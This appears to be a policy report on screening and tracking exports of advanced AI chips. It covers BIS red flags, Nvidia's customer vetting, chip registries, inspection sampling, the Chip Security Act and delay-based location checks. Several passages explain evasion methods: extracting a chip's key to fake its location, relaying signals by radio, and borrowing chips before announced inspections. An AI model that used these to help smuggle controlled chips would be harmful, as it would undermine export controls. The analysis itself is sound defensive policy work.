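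If a seller sees no red flags, BIS generally lets it rely on what the customer says without verifying it. A seller that does see a red flag has to investigate, and may go ahead once it has a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A seller that proceeds anyway risks a finding that it knew about the violation. BIS applies similar reasoning to banks that finance suspicious exports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

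BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A company can be treated as knowing what any one of its employees knows. These rules remove much of the incentive for wilful ignorance that the Prodigy ruling created. A seller that noticed nothing odd could still ask very little without penalty, but the November rule's requirement to investigate customers makes this harder.

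### Checking the Malaysian company

*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS published that May, lists 11 red flags specific to AI chips and recommends a series of checks. The table applies some of them to the Malaysian order.

| What the seller should check | What it finds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer receive advanced chips before October 2022? | No, the company is new | Every honest newcomer would give the same answer |
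| Does it have real premises and an online presence? | A lease and a recent website | A front company can rent a building |
| Does the site have enough power, cooling and space? | A 12-megawatt connection | The racks could leave after an inspection |
| Where is its ultimate parent based? | Apparently Malaysia | The 40% shareholder may act for someone else |
| Do its users have Chinese headquarters? | A signed statement that they do not | The statement may be false, or the tenants may change |

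The first check provides little information about a customer. BIS considers it a red flag if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on them began, but also if the customer received some and its purchases then rose significantly. Few serious buyers would avoid both flags in a market that has grown more than threefold a year.

A red flag is useful only if diverters raise it more often than honest buyers do. Suppose 2% of buyers are diverters. If all diverters and 90% of honest buyers raise a flag, a buyer who raises it has only about a 2.2% chance of being a diverter. If half of diverters but only 5% of honest buyers cannot show that they have enough electricity, a buyer who fails that check has about a 17% chance of being a diverter. The electricity check is far more informative in this example, even though half of diverters pass it.

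BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, such as this one. It suggests getting a written statement that the site can run the servers, and considers it best practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. The seller should also ask where the racks will be installed and whether the company will use, rent out or resell them.

On these facts, Nvidia should not ship until someone identifies the owner of the 40% stake. Since the order now needs a licence, Nvidia would include its findings in the application, and a BIS official would make the final decision.

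### From the delivery address to the parent company

BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the test into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, leaving exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied.

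BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the license requirement covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A seller therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, just as it did to supply the parent in China. By BIS's account, this had been true since 2023.

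Buyers had evidently not treated the rule as settled. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Chinese AI companies had bought chips legally through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and described the guidance as closing a loophole. If BIS is right, there was no loophole, and sellers had been making unlicensed sales that nobody stopped. BIS said that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

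BIS advised in January 2009 that providing remote access to computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The May 2025 guidance warned that selling chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers might require a licence, but only if the seller knew that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Since November 2026, a licence may be required whatever the models' purpose if the computing power is above the limit. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

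Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. A supplier that screened its customers carefully under one reading of the law could therefore find that BIS reads it differently.

### Nvidia's list of approved customers

After the May 2026 guidance, Nvidia reportedly went further and drew up a list of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips. The *Financial Times* first reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *Nvidia builds a white list*, the vetting excluded more than half of Nvidia's previous customers in the region and was strictest in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Excluded companies could reapply if they made changes.

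Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that Nvidia sent staff to data centres, verified contracts and interviewed the people who would use the chips. These checks are close to those BIS had recommended a year earlier. Both outlets attribute the list to pressure from Washington after criminal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over alleged smuggling.

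Much about the list remains unconfirmed, and Nvidia has not commented on it publicly. The reports do not include the number of companies left on it, the identities of the officials who applied the pressure, or what those officials asked for. The share of chips affected also cannot be inferred from the share of customers removed, because a few large cloud companies may buy more than hundreds of small ones.

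Nvidia could have excluded more than half of its Asian customers even if far fewer than half were smugglers. If 20 out of every 100 were diverters or lacked a licence they needed, and the new checks caught them all, Nvidia would still have had to drop over 30 of the other 80 to exclude more than half. Some of those may have had poor paperwork or a shareholder they could not explain. Dropping them would cost Nvidia little during a shortage.

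Nvidia tightened its policy again in November, when it reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The rule that took effect twelve days after the article uses a different test, so a large cloud company could earn 90% of its revenue outside China and still rent more computing power to Chinese companies than the rule permits.

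On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cited another *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

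Dominance matters here because Dell and Supermicro, though large companies with their own customers and export duties, depend on Nvidia for chips. By putting pressure on Nvidia alone, the American government can influence sales in which Nvidia does not deal directly with the buyer. The Malaysian company's order would have been stopped whichever of these server makers it had approached.

### No hearing for a refused buyer

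A critic could object that a private list lets Nvidia damage a company without giving it a hearing. Nvidia has not published its criteria, so an excluded company may not know what to change. The Next Web suggests that an honest Malaysian or Singaporean operator could lose its place because of a shareholder it cannot easily explain. The operator might already have leased a building and signed up tenants.

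The usual argument that companies may choose their customers, and that Nvidia owes a buyer no more of a hearing than any other seller does, is weaker for a dominant supplier acting under government pressure than for a shop. Officials could bar a buyer themselves by putting it on the Entity List, but they would have to publish its name, and it could ask them to remove it. A private list gives the government much the same result without requiring it to make or defend a decision.

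The official process is not especially fair either. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. A licence requirement might not help an excluded buyer much, because the exporter normally applies for the licence. If Nvidia has dropped the Malaysian company and does not apply, officials will not consider the company's case.

Keeping screening criteria secret is a weak reason to deny refused buyers the kind of notice proposed earlier. Secrecy has some value, since published criteria could teach diverters how to pass, but BIS has already published its red flags and recommended checks, so a competent diverter knows roughly what Nvidia will ask.

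Refusing a sale under informal pressure is also risky for Nvidia, because competition law gives more protection to refusals that the law requires. A written instruction from BIS would give Nvidia a better defence and the buyer a public body to complain about.

### Seagate and the last remaining seller

When few companies make a product, one that keeps selling can undo the effect of the others' refusals, as happened with hard drives. In August 2020 BIS tightened its restrictions on Huawei, which was already on the Entity List. Sellers now needed a licence to supply Huawei with certain products made abroad if the factory's key equipment derived from specified American technology or software.

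Only three companies could make hard drives. Two promptly announced they had stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, announced in September 2020 that it would continue, and became Huawei's only hard drive supplier. According to BIS, Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion over the next year or so and extended it more than $1 billion in credit. Huawei agreed to buy over five million drives and named Seagate a "key strategic supplier".

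In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, the agency's largest standalone administrative penalty at the time, and required several years of audits. BIS also issued a five-year order denying Seagate export privileges but suspended it, so it would take effect only if Seagate broke the rules again. Seagate admitted the conduct but said it had believed the sales were legal.

The case supports regulating every supplier in a concentrated market. The more completely Seagate's rivals obeyed, the more business Seagate could gain by not obeying, and a voluntary promise would have done little to prevent that. But a market of three companies is easy to watch, and BIS had to act against only one of them to end the sales.

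The size of the penalty is less reassuring. BIS put it at more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit from the sales. If a company keeps its profit and is fined exactly double that amount if caught, it still gains on average from breaking the law when its chance of escaping is more than half. Seagate had little chance of escaping because it had announced its plans, but a supplier that quietly overlooked a front company would be more likely to escape. The threat of losing its export privileges would probably deter Nvidia much more than a fine.

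The penalty also came late, more than 18 months after the last sale, when Huawei already had the drives. Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei, so the case is little evidence of whether a supplier can detect a buyer that hides its identity.

### What screening can find out

Screening works best on facts that exist before delivery and someone other than the buyer can confirm. A seller can look up a company's registration, compare names with official lists, and ask the electricity company whether the site has 12 megawatts of power available. The seller can also reject a reseller that will not name its customer. These checks should stop careless diverters and force competent ones to spend money on a real building and a convincing business.

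Ownership is harder to check because register entries show who holds the shares, but not always who makes the decisions. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia sold its most advanced chips to companies that were American-owned on paper but under Chinese control. If the report is right, buyers with American parent companies, which the November rule exempts, need closer inspection.

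No check before delivery can rule out a later resale. The Malaysian company could intend to keep its racks, then run short of money a year later and sell 30 of them. It could also accept a Chinese tenant it had not expected. The November rule requires the data centre's owner or operator to get a licence before such a tenant exceeds the limit, but Nvidia may never hear about the tenant.

Export-control screening does not cover careless AI development. None of BIS's red flags concerns whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, so an American company that planned to skip those tests could answer every screening question truthfully and still receive its AI chips.

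## Reporting sales and tracking chips after delivery

Some diversion happens long after the seller has finished its checks. A reporting duty can help officials notice it, but how much depends on what the supplier has to report: production and sales totals, the owner of each accelerator, suspicious orders, or each accelerator's location.

### Four kinds of report

Production and sales totals are the easiest data to supply. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of accelerators it sells, so outsiders rely on rough estimates such as Epoch AI's. Exact totals would tell a government nothing about any particular developer, but they would show how fast computing power is growing and help the government check other records. For example, if TSMC reported a million finished chips and the suppliers could account for only 990,000, the other 10,000 would need to be explained.

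Ownership reports would add limited information, because outsiders already know which companies own most leading AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners elsewhere. A duty to report owners would mainly help identify those in this last group, which would include any front companies.

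Ownership also shows what a company could train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Malaysian compute provider in the earlier example wants 7,200 B200s, each capable of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the calculation would be:

7,200 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

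10²⁵ ÷ (6.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.5 million seconds, or about 18 days.

An official who knew only who owned the chips could tell that the company was able to cross the EU's threshold in under three weeks, but not whether it was actually doing so, running a chatbot, or renting the chips to a hundred small tenants.

Reports of suspicious orders, including refused ones, can reveal a buyer that tries one supplier after another. But sellers who fear punishment for failing to report may report almost everything, and American financial firms already file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year. A large, well-known developer with careless testing would not appear in these reports, because its orders would look normal.

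A chip's location is the most useful information for detecting diversion. Epoch AI's search for large data centres found sites housing only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. If 30 of the Malaysian company's 100 racks were moved to another site, they would need only about 3.6 megawatts there, so satellites might miss them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. However, location reports would look normal if a chip stayed in Malaysia while a forbidden customer used it over the network.

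A supplier could in theory also report what its chips compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews designs for counting operations inside the chip and concludes that they still need research. He cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to stop an owner from falsifying the counts. Even an accurate count would show only how large a training run was, not whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

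### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry keeps one record of each accelerator's reported owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found location registries in seven and production tracking in six. They favour tracking every new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre, which they think is workable because so few companies handle those steps. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments and buyers would accept such a system.

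A registry for one country's exports could work much like a vehicle register. Each accelerator would need an identifier that is hard to copy. A serial number on a label is easy to reprint, but a chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and prove it has the key without revealing it. The registry would also need a rule for what counts as one chip, since Huang has counted the two pieces of silicon in a B200 separately.

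The seller and the buyer would both report each transfer. If only sellers reported, a dishonest distributor could name a buyer that had never heard of the sale. Nvidia would record that it had shipped 7,200 accelerators to a server maker, which would confirm that they had arrived. The server maker and the Malaysian company would then do the same. Each accelerator would stay in the seller's name until the buyer accepted it, so someone would always have to explain a missing one.

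Resale would follow the same procedure, with the same checks on the new owner. Scrapping is an easier way to cheat, because a scrapped chip leaves the register permanently. If 5% of its accelerators failed each year, the Malaysian company would write off 360 a year, or five racks, and could falsely include some working chips. The registry could prevent this by keeping a failed chip in its owner's name until the manufacturer took it back or an approved recycler confirmed its destruction.

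### How many chips inspectors must check

A register is only as accurate as the reports in it, so someone has to compare it with the actual chips. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every accelerator. If 1% are missing and inspectors look for 100 chosen at random, they have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding that at least one is missing.

The table shows how many of the Malaysian company's 7,200 accelerators they would have to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

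| Accelerators missing | Share of the total | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 (30 racks) | 30% | 9 |
| 360 (5 racks) | 5% | 59 |
| 72 (1 rack) | 1% | 292 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 2,506 |

Inspectors thus need very few checks to detect a large theft, but to detect a loss of seven accelerators they must check more than a third of the site. The number of checks depends mostly on the share of accelerators missing, not on the size of the data centre. At a site with 720,000 accelerators, inspectors could detect a 1% loss with 299 checks. But that loss would be 7,200 accelerators, as many as the entire Malaysian order, and detecting the loss of a single rack would take more than 29,000 checks.

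These figures assume that inspectors draw serial numbers from the register and then ask to see those chips. If they instead picked machines while walking around the building, they would never select a missing one. In either case, inspectors would also have to confirm each chip's identity electronically, because an empty case with the right label looks convincing.

Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. The objection is sound, because an owner with a month's warning could borrow accelerators from another site, and inspectors might have to visit both sites on the same day to detect this.

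### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have been trying to make some of this compulsory. Eight of them introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on every covered chip before export. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves room for measures outside the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

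The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a later version, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It covers accelerators for AI data centres that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It applies regardless of market share, so a small distributor has the same duty as Nvidia, and Google would have it when shipping TPUs to its own data centres abroad. Foundries do not have to provide security mechanisms unless they also design the chips. None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States, so the amendment would give officials no new information about a developer in Texas.

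Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The permitted methods include:

- **Audits:** periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site.
- **Attestations:** periodic statements that every chip is accounted for. The company making them must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or be one that the secretary considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries must also show that they securely control the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
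- **Location signals:** electronic checks against a trusted server whose position is known.

The duty to report diversion has changed more than once. As introduced, the bill required licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Under the committee's broader version, which Rehman quotes, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would therefore have to report a chip that did not respond, even if nobody had evidence of a crime. The committee's version required the final rule to include this duty, but the June version makes it optional ("may include").

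Without a reporting duty, an exporter could have a working location check and not tell BIS about the problems it found until BIS asked. But a reporting duty might send BIS more alerts than it could handle. If the rule covered five million exported accelerators and 0.1% were still not responding after the repair period, BIS would have 5,000 cases to review. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would give BIS extra work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

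The June version also allows the secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting it. This would amount to a chip registry, but the secretary would not have to create it. The Congressional Budget Office expects such demands to cost companies without a licence less than $214 million a year in total, because those companies should already have the information. The estimate excludes what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, because budget law does not count a condition of an export licence as a mandate.

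FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The bill is more likely to detect smuggling than to prevent it, because an alert arrives after the chips have left. The risk of an alert could still deter some buyers. The effect would also take time to build, since the rule would not cover chips already installed abroad unless their owners transferred them.

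### The defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. The House approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures were candidates for the final bill and that security concerns surrounding Huang had made their passage more likely.

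According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach all three. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval they needed. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text, so the June version of the Chip Security Act is only a guide to what may become law.

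The AI Overwatch Act would move through Congress with the Chip Security Act. It would ban sales of accelerators as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The third measure would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). This is probably the MATCH Act, whose text appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Of the three, only the Chip Security Act mainly concerns what happens to a chip after a lawful sale.

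### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location signal relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare an answer in advance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes all of Peninsular Malaysia and none of mainland China.

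The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, because cables rarely run straight and routers and the chip take time to respond. If these delays used up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 kilometres, but the measurement would show only that it was within 1,000. Combining the limits from several servers in different places can narrow the area, and repeated checks help because the fastest reply gives the tightest limit.

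The method is therefore good at telling continents and distant countries apart but poor near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out a site across the Chinese border. Someone could also send the signal by radio, which travels about 50% faster than light in fibre. A 10-millisecond reply could then come from up to 1,500 kilometres away.

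A slow reply to a signal does not prove that a chip has moved, because network congestion can also delay replies. A missing reply is even weaker evidence, since the chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected for security reasons. Officials would still have to investigate, and an inspector might quickly settle a case that many more signals could not.

The main security weakness is the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted it from the chip could fake the chip's location. A small computer left in Malaysia could then respond to location checks in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen. Ansari thinks that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so hardware for monitoring AI should aim to make tampering evident, much as nuclear inspectors' seals do. For exported accelerators, this suggests combining electronic checks with occasional inspections, so that a smuggler would have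 to defeat both.

### Can suppliers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

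Both sides have an interest in the answer, and they may be discussing different things. An audit or a signed statement is clearly feasible, and the June version would allow either if the secretary accepted it. Signal checks are harder, and one that defeats a smuggler with a good laboratory is much harder to build than one that works for cooperative customers. The association also represents companies with less money and fewer software engineers than Nvidia. Foster's account is decent evidence that Nvidia could make its chips report a rough location, but not that the reports would be hard to fake.

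The June version limits what officials could do to make faking harder. They could not use it to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, or a feature that might hinder the chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A location check would therefore have to use software and the chip's existing protection for keys. Officials could require stronger mechanisms later, but the first assessment of these is not due for two years, and a requirement could take up to two years more.

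In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor the performance of their accelerators across data centres. Newsroom America reports that the software could also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install the software, so in its present form it would mostly locate chips that have not been smuggled. It still makes the claim that tracking is impossible less believable.

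### Privacy, trade secrets and foreign buyers

Privacy is a fairly weak objection to recording where a data centre's chips are, because the address of a commercial building is rarely personal information. The bill also excludes products that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, so it would not track gamers' computers. The objection would be stronger if officials interpreted "end-user" to include a compute provider's customers. The record would then show which hospitals, law firms and political groups rented computing power, even though their names would reveal little about diversion.

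Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A rival could infer a developer's plans from how many accelerators the developer owns and where it is installing them. If the reports passed through Nvidia, the company would learn more about customers that also compete with it, such as Google. Data centres could instead report directly to the authority, which would ask Nvidia only to confirm serial numbers. The authority's list would still be valuable to spies and thieves, so the authority would need to protect it well.

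Tracking features could also make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that rely on the chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on the design. Software that only signs a number and returns it gives an attacker far less to exploit than software that can read the chip's memory or accept remote commands. Publishing the code for outside experts to examine would help, but a buyer would still have to trust that the chip ran the published version.

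That trust is already weak in some countries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A government in Europe or Southeast Asia might have milder doubts but still dislike sending an American agency regular reports about its national data centre. Scher and Thiergart think electronic checks have an advantage here because they can reveal only a chip's general location and do not require foreign inspectors to enter the building.

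The choice of method could also favour American buyers. Oracle could sign a statement for its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company might have to accept audits or signal checks unless the secretary judged it reliable. Some difference is reasonable because Oracle has more to lose from a false statement, but a local company with a clean record should be able to earn the same treatment. The June version would let the secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, enough foreign chips were available outside the rules, and other export-control powers had not solved the problem. The secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. By the time the secretary had figures showing that foreign buyers had moved to untracked chips, many of them might already have rewritten their software and be slow to return.

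## Selling only to buyers who meet safety conditions

Under conditional access, a buyer must take safety measures, such as testing its AI models, to get accelerators, and must keep taking them to get more. This goes further than screening, which only establishes facts about the buyer.

How hard a condition is to enforce depends largely on when it is checked. Before shipping 100 racks to the Malaysian compute provider, a seller can confirm that the building has guards. Checking that the company still employs them two years later requires repeated inspections, and any penalty has to work on a company that already has its chips. A condition built into the chip would need no inspector, because the chip would stop or slow down without a valid licence. The American rules so far rely on checks before and after the sale.

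### The 2025 terms for approved data centres

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set the most detailed conditions. Data-centre companies could apply to become "validated end users", who could import accelerators without a licence for each order. Companies from the United States and its close allies could seek approval for sites in many countries. The Malaysian company could have applied only for national approval, and only if its government had an arrangement with Washington.

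BIS's terms for these companies had 19 clauses. The table shows some of the main ones. In it, "Chinese" stands for every country under an American arms embargo.

| Subject | What the company had to do | How officials would know |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Be free of Chinese ownership, control or influence | Review before approval, then reports of Chinese stakes |
| Equipment | Stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking gear | Proof before approval |
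| Cybersecurity | Meet a federal standard for highly sensitive cloud systems | Yearly attestation by an accredited outside assessor |
| Building | Have no windows in server areas, and have constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response | BIS audits |
| Chips | Account for chips at each site, including lost, broken and resold ones | Reports every February and August |
| Training | Get permission to train the largest models outside the United States and its close allies | Company records and BIS audits |

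A company approved for several countries could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

Some of the strictest terms protected model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months means sending about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 words of text, every second. A popular chatbot easily exceeds that rate, so the rule covered ordinary commercial services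 as well as research sites.

However, the terms did not apply to intentional publication, so a company could guard a dangerous model against theft and then post it online for anyone to download. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival state from stealing American technology, but much less sense if the aim is to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them.

Nobody found out whether the terms would work. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some security terms. In May 2025, just before the 120 days ran out, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

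The rule nevertheless remained formally in place. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional watchdog, found that the announcement was not a final action. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a draft replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. For 18 months, therefore, data-centre owners who wanted to plan around American conditions faced a published rule that differed from the one being enforced.

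### The 2026 rule on sales to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips, but not the B200, which is too powerful to qualify. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse such exports. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

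The exporter's application must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and protects its building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the application must also list the intended remote users who are, or whose parent companies are, in China or seven other countries. Such a buyer needs BIS's permission to pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Military users may not get any access.

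Other conditions protect American customers. Exports must not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity away from chips for the American market. For each chip model, the computing power exported to China must also not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance would stop growing once American customers moved on to newer chips.

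The rule also requires outside testing of the chips, though not of the buyer's AI models. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips are no faster than the application says. This guards against a supplier shipping faster chips than the licence allows, which is a real risk but a small part of a safety official's concerns.

The test must take place in the United States, although TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips that enter the country on their way to certain foreign buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The government therefore earns money from sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

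The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Most of these conditions rest on documents that the exporter supplies, so the conditions accomplish little if nobody has time to question those documents. Fast approval isn't necessarily careless, though, since officials can be slow for bad reasons.

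### What China bought

The rule produced few sales at first. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was by then thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

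Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

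The Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI estimated that an H100 cost $25,000 in 2024, and at that price $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the figure of 600,000 is too high. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so exporting that many would also have required at least 1.2 million H200s to go to American customers first.

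The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether conditions change how buyers behave. Few chips arrived, and a buyer that cannot import its chips has little reason to spend money meeting a foreign government's terms.

### What a safety rule would demand

The anti-theft conditions would be the most useful of these to a safety official. Neither regime's conditions cover whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities or how it responds to bad results. Protecting American supply could make AI less safe, because a careless developer in Texas would get its chips before a careful one in Shanghai. In BIS's announcement, Kessler defended the January rule on other grounds, saying that the sales would strengthen American technology and that export controls should protect national security.

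A rule meant to make AI development safer would probably include conditions like these:

| Condition | Evidence | Can anyone check it before the first delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Security audits and staged break-ins | Mostly, if the data centre already exists |
| Get approval before a very large training run | A plan, then records of the computing power used | Only the plan |
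| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Test results and access for outside testers | No, the model does not exist yet |
| Report serious incidents | Reports, system logs and whistleblowers | No |

A new buyer can meet most of the safety conditions only by promising to comply. The supplier gains leverage at the second order, when the buyer has a record and wants more chips that the supplier can refuse to sell. A developer that broke its promise would keep the accelerators it already had. Losing access to new ones would hurt a company trying to stay at the front of a fast-growing field, but it wouldn't stop a company that already had enough chips for its planned training run.

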